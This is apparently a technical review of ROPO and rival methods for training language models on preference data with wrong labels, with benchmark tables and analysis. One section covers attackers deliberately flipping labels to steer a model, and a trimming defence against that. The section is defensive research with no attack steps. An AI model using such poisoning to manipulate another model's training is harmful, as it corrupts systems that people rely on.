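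The results for rDPO only partly support the claim that ROPO's advantage grows with noise, because ROPO's lead over rDPO grew clearly only on TL;DR. On the two instruction datasets, ROPO already led by 4 to 11 points without added flips. That lead hardly changed, since rDPO lost at most 3.7 points between 0 and 40% flips, about as little as ROPO. The tests also favoured rDPO in one respect, because the researchers chose its assumed flip rate ε separately for each dataset and flip rate but tuned ROPO's settings only on data without added flips.

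Liang and colleagues again attribute ROPO's lead without added flips to wrong labels already in the data. The UltraFeedback results do not fit that explanation well, because ROPO led DPO by 8.4 points for Llama-2 but only 0.5 for Mistral, although both models trained on the same labels. This may be because Mistral's DPO figure of 90.6 is the published score of Zephyr-7B-β, which another team trained, whereas the figures at 20 and 40% flips come from the researchers' own runs. A different training set-up could therefore account for part of DPO's apparent fall from 90.6 to 86.2 at 20% flips. ROPO's other leads could also be partly due to less well-tuned DPO runs.

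There is some evidence against the other possible explanation, that ROPO wins more because it moves further from the reference model. The researchers tried β = 0.1 and β = 0.5 and report that 0.5 worked best for summarization, so letting DPO move further with the smaller β evidently did not close the gap on TL;DR.

### Results by epoch

On TL;DR, Liang and colleagues also compared the methods after each epoch. With 20% of labels flipped, the win rates were:

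| Win rate on TL;DR, 20% flipped (%) | After epoch 1 | After epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, DPO | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| Mistral, ROPO | 68.8 | 77.8 |
| Llama-2, DPO | 42.4 | 39.2 |
| Llama-2, ROPO | 58.4 | 78.0 |

DPO got worse with more training, as one would expect of a model learning flipped labels. ROPO improved by 9 points on Mistral and almost 20 on Llama-2. If the first filtering step came after the first epoch, the mixed loss alone produced the initial lead of 12 to 16 points.

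The TL;DR figures in the main table appear to come from DPO's best epoch and ROPO's third, so ROPO's lead is not due to comparison with a late, overtrained DPO model. If anything, this choice of epochs favours DPO. On Llama-2 without added flips, for example, ROPO reached 82.0% after its second epoch, but the main table has 78.8%.

### What each step adds

To separate the parts of the method, the researchers added them one at a time for Mistral on UltraFeedback:

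| Win rate (%) | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| Mixed loss | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| Mixed loss and filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| Mixed loss, filtering and resampling | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part, but their results do not support this at any flip rate. The loss adds more to the win rate than filtering does at both 40% flips (3.7 points against 1.7) and 20% (1.4 against 0.6). Without added flips, resampling adds the most, 1.6 points, though at 40% it lowers the win rate by 0.4. All these differences except the 3.7 points for the loss are small enough to be due to chance.

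The paper doesn't test DPO with filtering but without the sigmoid loss, which would show how much the filter depends on that loss. It also reports the breakdown only for the combination of model and dataset on which ROPO gained least over DPO. Without the same breakdown on TL;DR, where ROPO's lead was largest, how much filtering contributed to those gains is unknown.

The settings mattered less. Changing α to 6 or 30 had little effect, though smaller values were slightly better for dialogue and larger ones for summarization. Filtering ratios of 20 or 30% worked better than 10%, and Liang and colleagues recommend 20%.

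Liang and colleagues name the fixed filtering ratio as the method's main limitation, since it can remove too much or too little data when the noise level is unknown. A ratio of 20% discards a fifth of the data even if every label is correct. If 40% of labels are flipped, even a perfect filter at that ratio leaves 25% of the remaining labels wrong. ROPO's loss needs no assumed flip rate, but the best filtering ratio still depends on the real one. They suggest adapting the ratio to the data as future work.

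### The cDPO baseline

cDPO did surprisingly badly in these tests. On Mistral with UltraFeedback it won 76.3% of comparisons without added flips, against 90.6% for DPO, and 58.9% at 40% flips. The paper's appendix prints the cDPO loss with its two weights swapped: ε, which is below one half, multiplies the loss for the given label, and 1 − ε multiplies the loss for its reverse. A model trained on that formula would learn to prefer the response labelled worse. The same swap appears in the proof that cDPO is not noise-tolerant, though the conclusion also holds for the correct formula.

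The paper does not show whether the code had the same error, and the results give some reason to doubt that it did. Under the swapped loss, flipping labels would weaken the push towards worse responses, so cDPO's win rate should rise with noise, but on Mistral with UltraFeedback it fell by 17 points. Without added flips, cDPO also scored slightly above DPO on Alpaca Comparison with Llama-2. Whatever the cause, the low UltraFeedback scores are weak evidence against cDPO as Mitchell proposed it.

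### More realistic noise in the ICML version

The second version tested only random flips, the kind of noise its theorems assume. Liang and colleagues added four practical noise settings for the 2025 ICML paper. According to the abstract, ROPO significantly outperformed all baselines in these settings and under random flips, and its advantage grew with the noise rate.

Realistic noise can be harder to handle, particularly for the filter. If labellers err mostly on pairs of similar quality, a well-trained model will have margins near zero on many of the wrong labels, so their losses will be moderate. The largest losses will then be on labels that contradict a clear preference, which may be rare mistakes or minority views.

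## Tests by other groups and newer methods, 2025 and 2026

Three groups have run ROPO as a baseline on their own data. Each was promoting a competing method, which outperformed ROPO overall. Their comparisons of ROPO with older methods (DPO, cDPO and rDPO) are more informative, because the researchers had less at stake in those results. None of the three papers clearly shows that its ROPO baseline included more than the loss function.

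### Random flips

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, introduced Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM), which trains two models side by side. In each batch, each model picks the pairs with the lowest loss, and the other model trains on them. The group used Llama-3.2-3B and flipped 0, 20 or 40% of the labels at random. They first trained separate reward models, applying each loss to the difference between two reward scores instead of DPO's margin. The table averages the share of test pairs that these models ranked correctly, over three training datasets:

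| Reward-model accuracy (%) | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss (as in DPO) | 72.6 | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| cDPO | 72.6 | 69.9 | 61.9 |
| rDPO | 74.1 | 70.0 | 62.3 |
| ROPO | 73.2 | 69.7 | 57.7 |
| CRM | 76.9 | 74.2 | 68.2 |

On average, ROPO performed about as well as the other corrections at 20% flips and came last at 40%. Its accuracy at 40% varied widely between datasets. After training on UltraFeedback, ROPO had the best accuracy of all five methods on held-out pairs from the same dataset (65.3%), but after training on Anthropic-HH it scored 52.8%, little better than guessing. Reward models may be a poor setting for ROPO's loss. DPO training starts with every margin at zero, where the loss gives each label full weight, but a new reward model starts with random scores, so some correct labels begin with little influence.

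The group also trained chat models directly with each method, and GPT-4 compared their answers with those of a CRM-trained model. With 40% of labels flipped, CRM won 69% of comparisons with ROPO on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts. It won about the same share against DPO, 64% against rDPO and 83% against cDPO. On MT-Bench, ROPO did better than DPO (CRM won 68% against ROPO and 76% against DPO), but rDPO again did best against CRM.

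Zhang and colleagues describe ROPO's filtering step but list only the mixed loss as the objective for their ROPO baseline. In another experiment, they trained a single reward model that discarded the pairs on which its own loss was highest. With 40% of the labels flipped in Anthropic-HH, it scored 67.6% on RewardBench, a public test for reward models, compared with 64.4% for standard training and 74.4% for CRM. A single model that saw the pairs in order from easy to hard, with no filtering, scored 71.5%. The group attributes the self-filtering model's weaker result to confirmation bias, in which a model that selects its own data keeps the labels that agree with its mistakes. ROPO's filter could have the same problem, but this experiment doesn't test it, because the self-filtering model discarded pairs within every batch, while ROPO trains on all the data before it filters.

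Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, ran a broader comparison. A reward model judged each method's outputs against those of DPO trained on the same data, so a score of 50% means no better than DPO. On UltraFeedback without added label flips, across three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, ROPO averaged 59.6%, their own method averaged 60.7%, and no other method exceeded 50.2%. For one of those models, Qwen2.5-7B, the averages over seven sets of test prompts were 59.3% for ROPO, 48.3% for rDPO and 45.5% for cDPO. ROPO also scored higher than rDPO on a smaller sample judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

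ROPO did much worse on other datasets. Across all 57 combinations of dataset, model and test set, its win rate against DPO averaged 46.7%, with a low of 12.7%, while rDPO's averaged 55.5%, with a low of 36.9%. These figures imply that outside UltraFeedback ROPO won only about 39% of comparisons with DPO. The group used the same training recipe for every dataset, so settings that suit UltraFeedback may explain part of the gap.

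Cho and colleagues also flipped labels at random and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, this time judging every method against DPO trained on clean labels:

| Win rate on Vicuna prompts (%) | 5% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 49.4 | 46.9 | 35.0 | 26.9 |
| ROPO | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |

This is the best outside evidence that ROPO tolerates random flips. But it comes from only 80 prompts, so each figure is uncertain by about 11 points, and the table has no results for cDPO or for DPO on flipped labels. Vicuna was also the test set where ROPO had done best without flips. The paper describes ROPO as a loss combined with iterative filtering, but its main text does not specify whether the baseline included any filtering. Every method was trained for one epoch, which leaves little room for repeated training and filtering.

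### Flips that depend on the pair

ROPO's proof assumes random symmetric noise, in which every label has the same probability η of being flipped, but people make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. The proof factors 1 − 2η out of the average loss, which is possible only if all pairs have the same flip rate. When flip rates differ, noisier pairs get less weight, so the average loss can rank two models differently on noisy labels than on clean ones. This can happen even when every pair's flip rate is below one half, so its majority label is still right.

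For example, suppose clean labels always favour the better response. Of 100 pairs, 60 have a flip rate of 40% and the other 40 have no flips. Model A confidently ranks the 60 noisy pairs correctly and the other 40 wrongly, and model B does the opposite. On clean labels, A has the lower sigmoid loss, 0.40 against 0.60. On the noisy labels, A's loss is 0.64 and B's is 0.36, so training would favour the worse model. A model flexible enough to rank all 100 pairs correctly would have a lower noisy-label loss than either, 0.24, so the danger is greatest when a model can't fit all the pairs.

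Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tried to estimate the flip rate of each pair. Their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), minimizes

−log[(1 − ε_i)σ(t) + ε_iσ(−t)].

This is the ordinary likelihood of a noisy label, with a separate ε_i for each pair. A logistic regression predicts ε_i from the two responses' lengths, probabilities under the model and implicit rewards. It uses the average and absolute difference of each, which are the same whichever response the label favours. If ε_i exceeds one half, the gradient changes sign and the model learns the reverse of the label, which ROPO cannot do.

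FA-DPO begins with ordinary DPO and then alternates between updating the flip model and the language model. The DPO start is important because the loss stays the same if every ε_i becomes 1 − ε_i and all the model's preferences are reversed, so the loss alone cannot rule out a solution in which nearly all labels are wrong. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, the model ranked 97–99% of clean test pairs correctly with the DPO start and 77–85% without it.

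Xu and colleagues prove that FA-DPO has the same best solution as DPO on clean labels, provided its flip rates are accurate. To test it, they created a random logistic model of pair features, scored every pair with it and flipped all the labels that scored above 0.8. They adjusted the model so that this affected the desired share of the data. GPT-4o then compared outputs with those of the starting model, after training on UltraFeedback:

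| Win rate (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, 20% flipped | Llama-3.1-8B, 40% | Mistral-7B, 20% | Mistral-7B, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 62.9 | 56.1 | 45.8 | 35.4 |
| cDPO | 64.5 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 34.6 |
| rDPO | 59.8 | 55.9 | 44.8 | 36.7 |
| ROPO | 62.8 | 50.3 | 54.3 | 36.4 |
| FA-DPO | 65.1 | 68.5 | 61.4 | 59.0 |

ROPO had a clear lead over the older methods (DPO, cDPO and rDPO) only for Mistral with 20% of labels flipped. For Llama with 40% flipped, it scored below all three. It ranked clean test pairs more accurately than they did in all four cases, but only by about one point.

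The test is harsher than it may appear because it flips every pair above the threshold, so the majority condition fails for exactly those pairs. The design also favours FA-DPO, whose flip model has the same logistic form as the one that created the noise, although the researchers limited it to the length features. Noise in real data may not follow such a formula.

The group also tested the much smaller Pythia-1B on HH-Golden, a variant of Anthropic-HH with a larger quality gap between the two responses. With no labels flipped, ROPO won 70.5% of comparisons and DPO won 87.0%. With 10% flipped, ROPO won 81.2% and DPO won 34.1%. Added noise should not raise ROPO's win rate by 11 points, so these results probably vary a lot between training runs. The paper cites ROPO's first version, describes it as a robust loss and doesn't mention filtering, so the baseline was almost certainly ROPO's loss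 without its filtering step.

### Where the three studies agree

In all three studies, ROPO's results depended heavily on the dataset, and it trailed DPO by the most on datasets other than UltraFeedback. The two studies that tested up to 40% flips also contradict the claim that ROPO's advantage grows with noise. In the reward-model test, ROPO was ahead of the standard loss at 20% flips and behind it at 40%. On Mistral with pair-dependent flips, its lead over DPO shrank from 8.5 points to 1. ROPO kept a clear lead over DPO at 40% only with Pythia-1B.

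The missing filter is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Liang and colleagues tested ROPO's loss without the filter, using Mistral on UltraFeedback, the score fell by only 3 points as the share of randomly flipped labels rose from 0 to 40%. Differences in tuning and in the kind of noise are at least as plausible. It is unclear from these studies whether ROPO is better than rDPO, because the ranking of the two methods changes with the dataset and the test.

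### Deliberate flips

An attacker who wants to steer a model can choose which labels to flip. ROPO's filter offers limited protection against this because it uses the model to identify wrong labels, and a successful attack changes which labels the model identifies as wrong.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose a defence that chooses pairs without using their labels. They study log-linear models, in which each response has a fixed feature vector. If v is the difference between the two vectors in a pair, flipping the label changes the pair's DPO gradient by exactly βv throughout training, because σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1, the same identity that makes the sigmoid loss noise-tolerant. The length of βv therefore measures how much harm a flip could do, and the defender can calculate it before training.

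Trim-K Robust-DPO removes the K pairs with the largest possible impact on the gradient, where K is an upper limit on the number of flipped labels. A softer version reduces their weight instead. If N is the total number of pairs and δ is the largest possible impact among those that remain, any K flips can shift the average gradient by at most Kδ/(N − K), in addition to the bias from removing the K pairs.

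ROPO would keep a high-impact pair whose label agrees with the model, whereas Trim-K removes it even if the label is correct. This can discard useful data, since pairs with very different responses may be the most informative. Both methods need a number set in advance, K for Trim-K and ρ for ROPO. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, hard trimming helped most when the flipped labels were concentrated on high-impact pairs. Their tests beyond log-linear models are preliminary.

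### Alternatives to a fixed share of discarded pairs

Dr. DPO, which Wu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, changes the weight of each pair without discarding any. It comes from distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model for a range of datasets close to the observed one. Its loss is

−β′ log mean[σ(t)^(1/β′)],

where the mean runs over the pairs and β′ controls the strength of the correction. The usual form of this technique gives extra weight to high-loss examples, to guard against the worst case. Dr. DPO's formula does the reverse. It multiplies DPO's gradient weight by σ(t)^(1/β′), up to a common factor, so a label that the model contradicts counts for less. At β′ = 1 the loss is −log(1 − S), where S is the average sigmoid loss. Over a whole dataset it then has the same best solution as the noise-tolerant part of ROPO's loss. In the 57 comparisons by Cho and colleagues,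 Dr. DPO averaged 50.3%, about level with DPO.

RE-PO estimates the probability that each label is correct. It uses expectation-maximization, a standard procedure that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting the model. In the simplest case, with a single flip rate η, the first step calculates

c = (1 − η)σ(t) / [(1 − η)σ(t) + ησ(−t)].

The second step trains the model with weight c on the given label and 1 − c on its reverse, and re-estimates η as the average of 1 − c. At η = 0.2 and t = −4, c is 0.07, so 93% of the weight goes to the reversed label. The net gradient weight, c − σ(t), is only 0.05 because the model already gives the reversed label a high probability. RE-PO therefore requires no filtering ratio or ranking of losses, but it depends on the model's probabilities being roughly right. It averaged 49.2% in the same 57 comparisons.

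Cho and colleagues' PLC-DPO sorts labels into correct, flipped and tied. It subtracts a running average from each margin, divides by a running standard deviation and converts the result into a weight for each category. The loss then combines DPO on the given label, DPO on the reversed label and a term that pulls the margin of a tied pair towards zero. Because the method measures margins relative to the average, a pair can look flipped even when the model agrees with its label, if it agrees less strongly than usual.

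RW-DPO, the method in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, avoids this by leaving the average in place. It gives each pair a reliability w between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the observed label as wσ(t) + (1 − w)σ(−t). Without a constraint, w would drop to 0 whenever the model contradicted a label, so the method adds a penalty on −log w. The reliability stays at exactly 1 for pairs whose labels the model agrees with or contradicts only mildly. When the contradiction passes a set threshold, w falls, and under some settings it can reach 0, which reverses the label. The number of pairs that RW-DPO changes therefore depends on how many labels the model firmly contradicts, whereas ROPO always discards the share ρ.

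Simulations in the same paper show that dropping a fixed share of pairs can increase error when no labels are flipped. They include a trimmed regression, which drops the highest-loss pairs much as ROPO's filter does. When flips occurred only on clear-cut pairs, trimming identified 94% of them, and 95% of the pairs it dropped were flipped. RW-DPO did about as well, with 95% and 91%. With no flips, however, the error in the estimated parameters was 0.72 for trimming, compared with 0.18 for RW-DPO and 0.16 for DPO.

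The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs with random flips. They measured how much weight each method put on reversed labels and what share of that correction fell on pairs that really were flipped. Win rates are against DPO trained on clean labels:

| | 10% flipped | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, win rate (%) | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO, win rate (%) | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
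| rDPO, win rate (%) | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO, win rate (%) | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO, win rate (%) | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |
| PLC-DPO, share of correction on flipped pairs (%) | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| RW-DPO, share of correction on flipped pairs (%) | 26 | 43 | 51 |

No more of PLC-DPO's correction fell on flipped labels than if it had been spread at random. Cho and colleagues' own diagnostics are more favourable. At 20% corruption, a flipped pair had a higher flip score than an unflipped one about 73% of the time. RW-DPO targeted flipped labels much better, but even with 30% of labels flipped, about half of its correction fell on unflipped ones. The researchers did not run ROPO, so there is no comparable figure for it.

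Targeting flipped labels more accurately did not produce better models, as the two methods' win rates are practically the same. Both also beat DPO when no labels were flipped, with 53.8% for PLC-DPO and 52.8% for RW-DPO, so some of their gain must come from something other than repairing the injected flips. It may come from handling errors already in UltraFeedback, or from giving less weight to labels that conflict with the model's own ranking, which ROPO's loss also does. RW-DPO never reversed a label in these runs because the chosen settings kept w above about 0.54, a value at which a label has almost no influence in either direction.

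Some errors in finding flips are unavoidable. The paper proves that if a label is equally likely to be flipped or correct, no method can tell which from that label alone with an error rate below 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the true reward gap. In the running example, where the gap is 1.39, the error rate is at least 20% even for someone who knows the true rewards. Finding every flip in a large dataset requires gaps that grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs. For 20,000 pairs, the gap must be about 10, which corresponds to a preference probability of about 0.99995. Much of real preference data consists of far closer calls.
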